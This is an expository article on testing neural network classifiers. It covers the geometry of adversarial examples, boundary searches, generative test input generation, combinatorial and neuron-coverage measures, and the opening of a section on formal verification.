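*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that, to alter the label given by a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that would do so. With 150,528 inputs, it must be about 388 times as long.

They also studied a search that falls between the two. The searcher picks m random directions and looks for the shortest harmful change that combines them. This reduces the factor from √d to √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the change found is only ten times as long as the shortest harmful change in any direction, and may still be too small to see. A tester can therefore ignore 99% of the directions and still find harmful changes, but has to search the rest rather than just sample them.

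Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on real networks, using four combinations of network and image collection with 1,000 images for each. They varied m from all d directions down to 1% of them, and the average results were within 10% of the formula's predictions. They did not report this comparison for a single random direction, where the theory is least precise. In one demonstration, a change built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" altered a network's answer without visibly altering the picture.

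For non-linear classifiers, the proof requires a decision boundary with little curvature. The researchers defined curvature at a point as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary there without crossing it, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. They could not calculate this for real networks, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary. The slices looked nearly flat, except where the regions of several classes met. Each slice contained the direction of the smallest change that alters the classification and one random direction, so the slices could not show whether the boundary bends in other directions that an attacker might choose.

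### Brittle does not mean hard to analyse

A linear model can be brittle, but its limits are easy to calculate from its weights. In the example above, a tester who can see the scores can work out all the weights from 150,529 tests, and then calculate the worst case for every possible image. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression.

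For a neural network, the same method may not find the most damaging change of a given size, because the slope at the original image may not hold at the altered one. The 89.4% failure rate is therefore a lower limit on how often an attacker could succeed with changes of that size.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear over such short distances, using a new method that calculates exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to another along a line. If the network were linear around the image, the image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this disproves the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion may be too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have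 similar slopes. But the result suggests that networks are least linear in the directions where small changes do the most harm.

### How close is the boundary, and how curved?

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around individual images. They used 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with ten images from each of its ten classes. Each image has 3,072 input values. They compared ordinary and adversarial training for two network architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. The networks classified all the chosen images correctly.

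In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model and trains it to classify them correctly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, this reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. They explain that random noise often has almost no effect on the score, so the model learns little from it.

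For each image, Paiton and his co-authors searched for the shortest change that would alter the label. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. The search is approximate, so a shorter change may exist in each case. To see what happens between these directions, they took 100 random combinations of them and measured the distance to the boundary along each combination. They did this with the first few directions, then with larger and larger sets, up to all 50.

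The table gives the accuracy of a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one after a change of a given length in the first or tenth direction. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by slightly more than 1/255.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
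|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A change of 0.5 fooled the ordinary network on every image in each of the first ten directions. The distance to the boundary grew mostly over the first few directions and kept growing slowly after the tenth. The changes to the ordinary network's images were still not noticeable in the fiftieth direction, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the twentieth.

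The boundary was usually about as close between the 50 directions as along them, though for some images it was much further away. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions rather than isolated points or thin spikes. However, they counted a boundary point only if its pixel values were within the allowed range. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point, so the boundary may be further away in many of the others.

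The number of harmful directions is evidence against a strictly linear explanation. A linear classifier with ten classes compares the score of the correct class with nine others. A change that leaves all nine comparisons the same cannot alter the answer, so a perfect search would find at most nine harmful directions at right angles to one another, ignoring limits on pixel values. For every CIFAR-10 image, the search found 50, the most it was allowed to find, so the boundary must bend even very close to the images.

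On MNIST digits, the distance to the boundary grew much faster from one direction to the next. A change of length 2 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 98.59% to 1.77% in the first direction, but only to 93.55% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. This is closer to how a linear classifier behaves, although Paiton and his co-authors think the search also had difficulty because most digit pixels are already near one end of their range.

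They measured the boundary's curvature at points around 50 of the CIFAR-10 images, in up to ten directions from each image. At each point, they measured it in every direction along the boundary's surface. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so they trained networks with smooth units for this part. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was fairly flat in random directions and noticeably more curved in the directions the search had found.

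This helps to reconcile the earlier findings. The slices that Fawzi and his co-authors drew looked flat, but each used a random direction. The lines that crossed many linear pieces led towards adversarial examples. Random sampling will therefore tend to make a model look more linear than it is in the directions where it fails most easily.

Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Distance and curvature depended far more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy. The networks with flatter boundaries were harder to fool, which seems to conflict with the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. But a flat boundary does not imply a linear score. Adversarial training also changed distance and curvature together, so the experiment cannot show that flattening the boundary made the networks harder to fool.

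### Which findings apply to other systems?

The square-root rule applies to any roughly linear score that depends on many inputs of similar importance. It matters much less when there are few inputs. For a lender's model with three inputs, the worst change is only about 1.7 (√3) times as effective as a random one.

The measured distances and curvatures are harder to generalise. They come from two architectures and small images, and the curvature results for the larger architecture cover only ten images and eight directions. They also describe inputs near images that the networks already classify correctly, whereas boundary tests at the ends of the pixel ranges would be far from any photograph. Distance has a rough visual meaning for images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but a sentence has no equivalent of moving every input by 1/255.

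Light haze over a road is an accidental change that alters many pixels together, so it is neither random noise nor the worst possible change. The results for restricted searches suggest that a change confined to a few directions can still do harm. However, those directions were chosen at random, so the results may not apply to weather, which does not change an image in random directions.

### When the ends of a range mean nothing

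For the age rule, a tester tries 17 and 18 because the rule sets the limit at 18. A pixel value also has a minimum and a maximum, but a photograph with one completely black pixel is not unusual. A corner of the input space is an image in which every colour value is either fully off or fully on. There are about 10⁴⁵³¹³ such images at 224 by 224 pixels, and nearly all of them look like coloured static. Words have no useful order, because alphabetical order has nothing to do with meaning. Replacing a single word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it.

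The correct output may also be undefined. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise, which have no correct digit. They had to invent a rule, so they counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network failed on 98.35% of the images and a linear classifier on 59.8%. A network of radial basis function units, which are strongly non-linear because they respond only to inputs near a particular point, failed on none. Non-linearity helped here, although such networks are poor at recognising varied images.

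When the inputs do make sense, the test oracle is often a person who labels each image. Labelling by hand is too slow for large test sets, so researchers usually assume that a slightly altered image should keep its original label. Goodfellow and his co-authors describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

The rule fails for larger changes, but it is unclear how large. Paiton and his co-authors found no fixed length of change at which an image becomes ambiguous to people. In their examples, a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2. So a tester who located the model's boundary exactly would still not know where the correct boundary was.

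A linear image classifier would have all the same problems, so non-linearity does not cause them. A full specification does not remove the difficulty either. In the datamorphic testing study, the researchers knew the hand-coded classifier's border exactly, but the models trained to copy the classifier still got the border wrong.

### Ordinary programs jump too

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains why testing is less informative for software than for most other engineered products. He contrasts software with analog systems, which are described by continuous functions. In an analog system, a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output, so the system contains "no hidden surprises". Engineers can analyse it mathematically and then use tests to confirm that each component stays within its normal operating range.

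The functions that describe software are not continuous. Older digital systems had so few states that engineers could test them all, and computer hardware repeats small circuits that they can test one at a time. Software has neither advantage. It follows from Parnas's argument that a tester cannot safely interpolate between two passed tests. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on assessing safety-critical software, similarly warns that such systems have many "sharp choice points", so a slight change in how people use a system may cause a large change in its behaviour.

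By this standard, neural networks should be easier to test than programs, because a ReLU network's score is continuous even though its label jumps at the decision boundary. But continuity helps a tester little unless there is also a limit on how steeply the score can change. The hidden peak in two dimensions is continuous, yet all 25 boundary tests missed it. With 150,528 inputs, even a gentle slope in each can add up to a large change in the score. Parnas's claim about analog systems therefore depends on more than continuity, and he relied on mathematical analysis as well as tests.

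Boundary testing works on programs because the specification or the code usually shows testers where the jumps are, and the program normally treats all inputs between two jumps alike. Parnas recommended dividing software into small programs that each handle only a few cases, so that people can analyse each one completely. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* argues that continuity is a useful idea for software too, despite the long-held belief that programs lack it.

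Analysis can also directly justify interpolating between test results. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) note that test results apply only to the values tested, and combine tests with an analysis of whether the function is monotone. If it is, the output for any input between two tested values must lie between the two test results.

Without such knowledge, ordinary code can be as hard to test as a trained model. Parnas distrusted the rule-based artificial intelligence programs of the 1980s, whose developers added a new rule whenever the existing ones failed. These programs consisted of explicit conditions, but he thought their behaviour was poorly understood and hard to predict. He also pointed out that nobody could write a reliable specification for the missile defence software, which had to tell warheads from decoys. Without one, he argued, even a mathematical proof that the program was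 correct would be meaningless.

### How much does each cause explain?

Discontinuity explains the least. Programs have more jumps than neural networks, and testers can deal with them when they know where to look.

Because the specification is missing, testers have little idea where to start and may not recognise a failure when they see one. This also makes checking slow. A person who spends ten seconds on each of 2,500 responses needs about seven hours. But the missing specification does not make a model's highest or lowest score harder to find, because testers can compare two scores without knowing the correct answer.

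The large number of inputs explains much of the brittleness of image classifiers, and why random tests miss it. But finding a model's extremes takes a very large number of tests only when the model has both many inputs and non-linear behaviour. The table compares the number of tests needed to find the highest response of a linear function with the number needed to find, to within 0.1, the highest response of a function when the tester knows only that its steepness is at most 10. Each input runs from 0 to 1.

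| Response | 2 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 11 |
| Non-linear, steepness at most 10 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁷ |

Adding eight inputs adds eight tests for the linear function but multiplies the number of tests for the non-linear one by about 4 × 10¹³. When there are few inputs, even a very irregular function is manageable to test. The sawtooth with a million teeth has only one input, so about ten million tests would find its maximum to within 0.1, if the tester knew how steep it was.

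Non-linearity is a slightly inaccurate name for the problem. A monotone response can be highly non-linear, yet two tests are enough to find its extremes if the tester knows whether each input raises or lowers the output. The difficulty comes from not knowing the shape of the response, and linearity is only one of the shapes that would make the extremes easier to find.

How much each cause matters therefore depends on the model. For a lender's model with three inputs and a steepness of at most 10, the formula gives 125,000 tests, which a computer can run quickly. For an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, a linear score would need 150,529 tests. If the score is non-linear, with a steepness of at most 10, the number of tests needed to guarantee the result in the worst case has more than 255,000 digits.

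## How can edge cases be searched for, and when has a tester searched enough?

A tester who cannot run enough tests to guarantee a limit can still use the result of each test to choose the next one. Such a search may need only a few dozen tests to find an edge case that random sampling would almost never hit. But the tests cluster wherever the search leads, so even a very large number may leave most of the input space untested.

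### Halving the gap between two answers

The simplest search starts from two inputs that a classifier labels differently. Suppose the lender's model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan of 10,000 euros but default on one of 42,000. The label must change somewhere in between. The tester tries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats.

| Test | Loan tried | Label | The label changes between |
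|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | will repay | 26,000 and 42,000 |
| 2 | 34,000 | will default | 26,000 and 34,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | will repay | 30,000 and 34,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 | will repay | 32,000 and 34,000 |
| 5 | 33,000 | will default | 32,000 and 33,000 |
| 6 | 32,500 | will default | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| 7 | 32,250 | will repay | 32,250 and 32,500 |

After 15 tests the gap is less than one euro. The number of input variables doesn't affect how quickly the gap shrinks. With two photographs of 150,528 values each, the tester changes all the values together along the straight line between the photographs, and 15 tests still shrink the gap by a factor of about 33,000.

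Suppose the model also predicts default for loans between 15,000 and 19,000 euros, because of some quirk in the training records. The table would look the same, because every test was at 26,000 or above. The label changes three times along this line, at 15,000, 19,000 and about 32,400, and the search found only the last. Different labels at the two ends guarantee an odd number of changes, but the search closes in on only one. If the ends have the same label, the search cannot start, even though the label may change and change back in between.

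Tests spaced 1,000 euros apart would have found the strip of refusals. But that takes 31 tests on this line, and there are infinitely many other lines.

### Searching for sudden changes

Halving must start from a pair of inputs with different answers, and boundary value exploration looks for such pairs. In boundary value analysis, the tester reads the expected borders from a specification, whereas *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* proposes running the program to find its actual borders. The tester can then decide whether each one should be there.

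The method scores a pair of inputs, a and b, by how much the output changes relative to the change in input:

(distance between the outputs for a and b) ÷ (distance between a and b)

This ratio is called the program derivative, after the derivative in calculus. For the age rule, let the output distance be 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they are the same. Ages 17 and 18 then score 1, ages 17 and 40 score 1/23, and ages 30 and 40 score 0. Neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of a border score highest.

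For other programs, the tester has to choose what "distance" means. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* uses one of the fastest measures to compute, the difference in length between the two outputs as text. One of its examples is a widely copied function that converts a number of bytes into a readable size. It turns 9,950,001 into "10.0 MB", while 9,949,999 should round to "9.9 MB". The second text is one character shorter and the inputs differ by 2, so the pair scores 0.5. But this measure scores any pair whose outputs are "2.1 kB" and "2.2 kB" as 0, because both texts have the same length.

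The automated version generates pairs across the whole input space, discards those with low scores and archives the rest. It then groups similar pairs so that the tester sees one example of each kind. In trials on four programs, broad sampling with a simple distance measure was enough to find interesting borders. More elaborate searches, which try small changes to a starting pair, found additional borders in some of them.

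This method can reveal borders nobody thought to specify. The earlier paper applied it to the date library of the programming language Julia. The library's stated maximum date is 31 December of a year with 15 digits, yet it accepted the next day as valid. Given 31 December of the following year, it raised no error and returned a date whose day was the 28th. Finding this behaviour required no test oracle, but a person still had to decide that it was wrong.

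### Is a classifier most sensitive at its border?

The program derivative assumes that outputs change fastest at borders. This is true by definition if the output is a label, but labels do not guide the search, because every pair of inputs within a class scores 0, however close it is to the border. Probabilities change gradually, so they can guide the search, but they may not change fastest at borders.

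*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) studies this mathematically for classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points with equal spread. With two classes, the best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability p that depends only on the distance from the border. The slope of p is α × p × (1 − p), where the constant α is larger when the classes are further apart or less spread out. The slope is α/4 at the border, where p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09α where p is 0.9. A search for the steepest change in probability would therefore end at the border.

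With three classes, the probabilities can change more slowly at the border than on either side of it. Suppose the centres of the clouds form an equilateral triangle. On the border between two classes, those two have equal probability, a, and the third has probability 1 − 2a. If a is above about 0.379, sensitivity peaks at the border. If a is between 1/3 and 0.379, as it is near the point where all three classes meet, sensitivity has a local minimum at the border. Panahi and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network trained on 21,000 points from three such classes. Moving away from the border in either direction, sensitivity rose where the probabilities had been 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and fell where they had been 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

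The slope of the score that a classifier converts into a probability doesn't always help a tester find the border between classes. In this model, with two classes and a common training method, the score is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and contains no information about where the border is.

The direction of steepest change is a more reliable guide to the border than the size of the change. Panahi and colleagues proved that, in their models with two or three classes, this direction crosses the border at right angles even where sensitivity is at its minimum. A search can therefore still find the border if it uses the slope only to choose a direction and then checks the label. The proof covers only these idealised classes, and it is not known how often real classifiers have low-sensitivity borders.

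### Evolving pairs of inputs

A search can also find failures that do not matter, because a network returns an output for any list of numbers, even one that represents nothing the system will ever encounter. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) call the inputs that a system should handle its "validity domain". Their tool, DeepJanus, searches for inputs at which a system starts to fail, so that testers can check whether those inputs lie inside this domain.

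DeepJanus does not change pixels directly. It represents a handwritten digit as a series of smooth curves, and a road as a smooth curve through a list of points. Moving one of the points that control a curve usually produces another plausible digit or road. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with inputs that the system handles correctly. Copy each one and alter one of the two copies slightly, to make a pair.
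2. Give each input a number that is positive if the system handles it correctly and negative if it fails. For a digit, this is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. For a car, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the centre.
3. Multiply the two numbers in each pair. A negative product means that the system handles one input correctly and fails on the other, so the pair straddles the border. Among the other pairs, a smaller product is better.
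4. Also score each pair on how similar its two members are and how different the pair is from those already in the archive.
5. Keep the best pairs, alter them again and repeat. Replace some of the worst with new pairs made from the original inputs.

A pair that straddles the border enters the archive if it is far enough from every pair already there. If it is too close to an existing pair, the archive keeps whichever of the two pairs has more similar members. Without a reward for differing from other pairs, early versions of the search got stuck in a tiny part of the border.

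Riccio and Tonella tested two digit classifiers, a good one with 99.11% accuracy and a poor one with 84.34%. Each run kept 100 pairs and continued for 4,000 rounds, so it tried about 400,000 altered pairs. They then showed people 90 images for each classifier from the failing side of the border. For the good classifier, people recognised 69 of the 90 as the intended digit, so most of these failures were on digits that people could still read, despite the classifier's high accuracy on ordinary test images.

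One study of a simulated self-driving car used American road-design guidelines to decide which roads were valid. Under these guidelines, a bend should have a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. A well-trained car left its lane almost only on invalid roads, while a poorly trained one also failed on many valid roads. Checking whether the failures occur on valid roads is more useful than counting them, because it distinguishes a car that needs more training from one that fails only on invalid roads.

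The number of pairs in the archive depends on the minimum distance the tester sets between them, so it does not measure how many failures the system has. A smaller distance lets in more pairs.

### Searching inside an image generator

Curves can describe digits and simple roads, but nobody has an equally simple description of a face or a street scene. For these, testers can use a generative model, a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. A small change to the code might alter the shape of a face or the lighting. Searching through codes rather than pixels avoids most meaningless images, such as the double exposure produced by averaging two photographs pixel by pixel. A code halfway between two others usually produces a single plausible image.

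In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested classifiers for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion MNIST clothing images. Their main method starts with the code for an image of one class and mixes in the code for an image of another. A binary search finds the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's label. If people judge that the resulting image still belongs to its original class, the new label is a mistake.

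They also varied a setting called truncation, which pulls each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the code unchanged, and lower values give more typical images. One version adapts ψ to each starting code. Another does no mixing and only lowers ψ until the label changes. Each setting had a target of 25 failures for people to check.

| Images | Method | Starting codes used | Valid failures out of 25 |
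|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Mixing, no truncation | 504 | 11 |
| Digits | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 |
| Digits | Mixing, ψ adapted to each code | 161 | 15 |
| Clothes | Mixing, no truncation | 431 | 23 |
| Clothes | Truncation only | 93 | 25 |
| Photographs | Mixing, no truncation | 275 | 13 |
| Photographs | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 |

Without truncation, 14 of the 25 supposed failures on digits and 12 of the 25 on photographs were invalid. A tester who counted changed labels without looking at the images would have counted about twice as many failures as there were. All of these images had already passed an automatic filter for similarity to the starting image.

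Truncation generally raised the share of valid images but made them more alike. On digits, a standard measure of the differences between images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. This is a drawback when searching for edge cases, because pulling every image towards the average moves the search away from rare ones. The method also starts only from images that the classifier labels correctly and confidently, so it will not find ordinary images that the classifier already mislabels.

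Changing a whole code at once makes a failure hard to explain, because the lighting, the pose and the object may all change. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that changes one feature at a time. In one experiment, the classifiers classified whether a person was wearing glasses. Removing the glasses should change the result, but raising the eyebrows should not. A second AI model, which can process both images and text, labels each changed feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. This replaces part of the missing test oracle, though the second model can also make mistakes.

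Chen and colleagues found a difference between two glasses-detecting classifiers that ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 99.70% and 99.17%. The researchers looked for changes to a single feature that cut a classifier's confidence by at least 40%, and counted only features that had this effect on more than one image. For the first classifier, 86 of 415 such cases involved an irrelevant feature, such as eyebrow height or clothing. For the second, 113 of 168 involved an irrelevant feature, such as lighting or face width.

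They then retrained the last layer of the first classifier on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. Its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on generated images it had not seen in training, and stayed at 99.7% on ordinary photographs. But the same generator produced the generated images in both the training and test sets, so the improvement may not extend to failures on images that this generator cannot produce. For example, if no photograph in a generator's training data contains light haze, there may be no code that produces a hazy road.

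### Combining named conditions

If testers can name the conditions that matter, they can combine them systematically. Consider three conditions with two values each: the road is dry or icy, the sun is high or low, and there is or is not a pedestrian. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every possible pair of values:

| Test | Road | Sun | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
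| 1 | dry | high | no |
| 2 | dry | low | yes |
| 3 | icy | high | yes |
| 4 | icy | low | no |

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values within small groups of conditions, such as pairs, instead of every combination across all conditions. It saves far more tests when there are more conditions. Ten conditions with five values each have almost ten million combinations. Each test includes 45 pairs of values, so tens of tests can be enough to cover every pair. At least 25 are needed, because any two conditions alone have 25 pairs of values. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests.

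The four tests above include an icy road with a low sun, an icy road with a pedestrian, and a low sun with a pedestrian, but never all three together. If the car fails only when all three occur, it passes all four tests. This scheme also fails on the function 0.5 + 0.5(2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1)(2x₃ − 1), as varying two inputs at a time did. If 0 stands for a dry road, a high sun and no pedestrian, and 1 for an icy road, a low sun and a pedestrian, the function returns 0 for all four tests and 1 for the other four combinations. In general, tests that cover every combination of t values can miss a failure that requires a combination of t + 1 values.

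In ordinary software, a tester can often argue from the code that only a few conditions interact. The tester can't make that argument for a trained network, where an adversarial example may depend on thousands of small pixel changes acting together. Combinatorial testing therefore suits a short list of meaningful conditions better than raw pixels. The tester also has to choose a specific case to represent each value, such as one angle for "low sun", and that test may not reveal a failure at another low angle.

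*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., 2026) describes Input Domain Coverage, a way to apply the idea when nobody has listed the conditions. It uses a generative model to reduce each image to a few latent features, then counts the combinations of those features that the tests include. This measures how varied the inputs are without using the internals of the network being tested.

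### Counting the parts of a network that tests have used

Testers of ordinary programs often add tests until they have run every statement in the code. This measure, called statement coverage, gives testers a definite stopping point, and aviation rules require measures of this kind for some software. It is almost useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of code multiply and add numbers for every input, so a single test runs nearly all of them.

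*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting the network's units instead. Researchers often call the units neurons, and they call this measure neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) ÷ (all units)

The complete MNIST test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. DeepXplore also searches for test inputs by running several networks trained for the same task and looking for inputs that make them disagree while activating new units, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tool can find failures without being given the right answer, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share.

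The hidden peak shows how neuron coverage can both help and mislead. In the two-dimensional version, the fifth of the five units is on only where the response is above 0. With the threshold at 0, the 25 boundary tests activate the other four units but never the fifth, so coverage is 80%. The inactive unit is a sign that the network can do something the tests have not shown. In the ten-input version, boundary tests activate 20 of the 21 units. A tester who accepted 95% coverage would stop there and wrongly conclude that the response is always 0.

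Full coverage does not find the maximum either. In two dimensions, adding a test at (0.35, 0.65) activates the fifth unit and brings coverage to 100%, but the response there is only half the maximum. Neuron coverage measures whether each unit has ever been active, while the network's linear pieces depend on which units are active together, so a few tests may activate every unit in a network with trillions of pieces.

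Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the coverage of ten networks using their ordinary test images. For a 54-layer ResNet, the same images gave 99.95% coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9.

### Coverage at the extremes and between layers

DeepGauge, a later set of measures by Ma and colleagues, records how strongly each unit responds. The tester notes each unit's lowest and highest output on the training data. One measure divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. The result again depends largely on the tester's choice of k. For a small five-layer network, Li and colleagues found 95% coverage with 10 sections per unit and 35% with 10,000.

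Each unit in a network has a lowest and a highest output on the training data. Neuron boundary coverage treats the range below the lowest and the range above the highest as two targets, and measures the share of all units' targets that the tests reach. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls these outer ranges "corner case regions". The measure resembles boundary testing, but the boundaries apply to values inside the network and come from its training data, not from a specification.

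Ordinary test images hardly ever reach these regions. In three small digit networks, Li and colleagues found that between 3.6% and 6.2% of units exceeded their highest output on the training data. They report neuron boundary coverage of less than 1% for the same networks. By their definition, that coverage should be at least half the first figure, or 1.8% to 3.1%. The exact values are therefore doubtful, but coverage is very low either way.

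A tester could raise this score by feeding in images of coloured static, but that would show little about how the system will behave in use. Some targets are also impossible to reach. If a ReLU unit's lowest output in training is 0, no input can push it lower. A tester therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the test inputs are too ordinary or the targets are unreachable.

Other measures are based on how units affect one another. They adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which tests whether each condition in a program can change a decision on its own. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and no unpaid debts. The tester needs one pair of tests in which changing only the income changes the decision, and another in which changing only the debts does.

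In a network, the decision is a unit in one layer, and the conditions are the units in the layer before it. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), the sign-sign version measures whether switching one unit between positive and negative independently switches a unit in the next layer. Other versions count a large enough change in value, instead of a change of sign, in one or both units. Two adjacent layers of 100 units each have 10,000 such pairs to cover.

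Li and colleagues measured how MC/DC coverage changed as they increased the number of test images from 100 to 6,400:

| Network | Sign-sign, 100 images | Sign-sign, 6,400 images | Value-value, 100 images | Value-value, 6,400 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 1.9% | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 layers | 14.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% | 67.4% |
| 7 layers | 1.9% | 11.9% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

Neither version gives a sensible stopping point. In the five-layer network, a tester using value-value coverage would stop after 100 images, while one using sign-sign coverage would still be below 6% after 6,400. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, offer a tool that reports all these measures together. The tool makes the measures easier to compare, but a tester still has to decide which one to satisfy.

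### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Most of the evidence suggests that raising coverage does not reliably expose more failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result given in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests that deliberately increased neuron coverage, and found that these exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the models towards a narrower range of answers. A review of this research, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), calls the empirical evidence generally discouraging.

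Kim and colleagues report that Input Domain Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced another measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together, without using a threshold. NLC outperformed earlier measures in their experiments, and Kim and colleagues accept the part of that study in which NLC guided a search for new test inputs.

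Kim and colleagues reject NLC as a way to decide when to stop testing. If two tests make a single unit output +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so measured coverage falls even though the tester has tried more inputs. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives a final value of 62.5, while running them last gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot aim for 100% coverage.

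Coverage measures with thresholds avoid these problems, because a unit stays covered once it has exceeded the threshold. They also have a definite maximum, but the threshold is arbitrary, and changing it can move the result from 20% to almost 100%. Nobody has yet found a natural unit to count in a network that works as well as statements do in a program.

Kim and colleagues also question how researchers judge coverage measures. In many studies, researchers expect a set of adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images because the adversarial set reveals more failures. But a set made up only of unusual cases may leave most normal behaviour untested, so a good coverage measure might give it a low score. By this argument, a measure that correlates weakly with failures may still be useful, but a tester cannot use high coverage on such a measure as evidence that few failures remain.

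The choice of coverage measure may matter less than one would expect from the effort spent on designing new ones. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compared searches that each tried to increase a different measure. Whichever measure guided the search, the others usually increased by a similar amount. The computation required varied substantially, and measures that do not track individual units consistently needed less. For guiding a search, a tester might as well use a measure that needs little computation.

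### Finding failures and setting limits

Whether a tester has searched enough depends on what the search is for. If the aim is to find failures and fix them, the tester can track how much searching each new failure takes. In Merabishvili and colleagues' study, a valid failure took about 46 starting codes for digits without truncation and about 4 for clothes with truncation alone. When new failures take a lot of searching to find, or closely resemble those already in the archive, it is reasonable to put the effort elsewhere. A different search method may still find more failures right away, as the difference between those two figures suggests.

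No amount of this kind of searching can establish an upper limit on the system's response. One valid failure proves that the system can fail, and the highest response found proves that the maximum is at least that high, but neither rules out something worse. The test at (0.35, 0.65) proves that the hidden peak reaches at least 0.5, and a better search could raise that lower bound to 0.9 or 0.99. Even a test exactly on the peak, where the response is 1, would not show that 1 is the maximum, because the tests alone cannot rule out a higher peak elsewhere.

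## Can a model's limits be proved instead of sampled?

Tests alone cannot establish a model's maximum, but someone with the weights can sometimes prove it by reasoning about all the inputs in a region at once. Computer scientists call this formal verification, and a program that does it is a verifier.

The tester gives the verifier a network and a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output should meet everywhere in that region. For the lender's model, a property might be that every applicant aged 30 to 65 who asks for at most 10,000 euros scores at least 50. The verifier then proves that no input in the region breaks the condition, returns a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or stops without an answer. To find the maximum output, the tester can check whether the output ever exceeds some threshold, then raise the threshold if it does or lower it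 if it doesn't.

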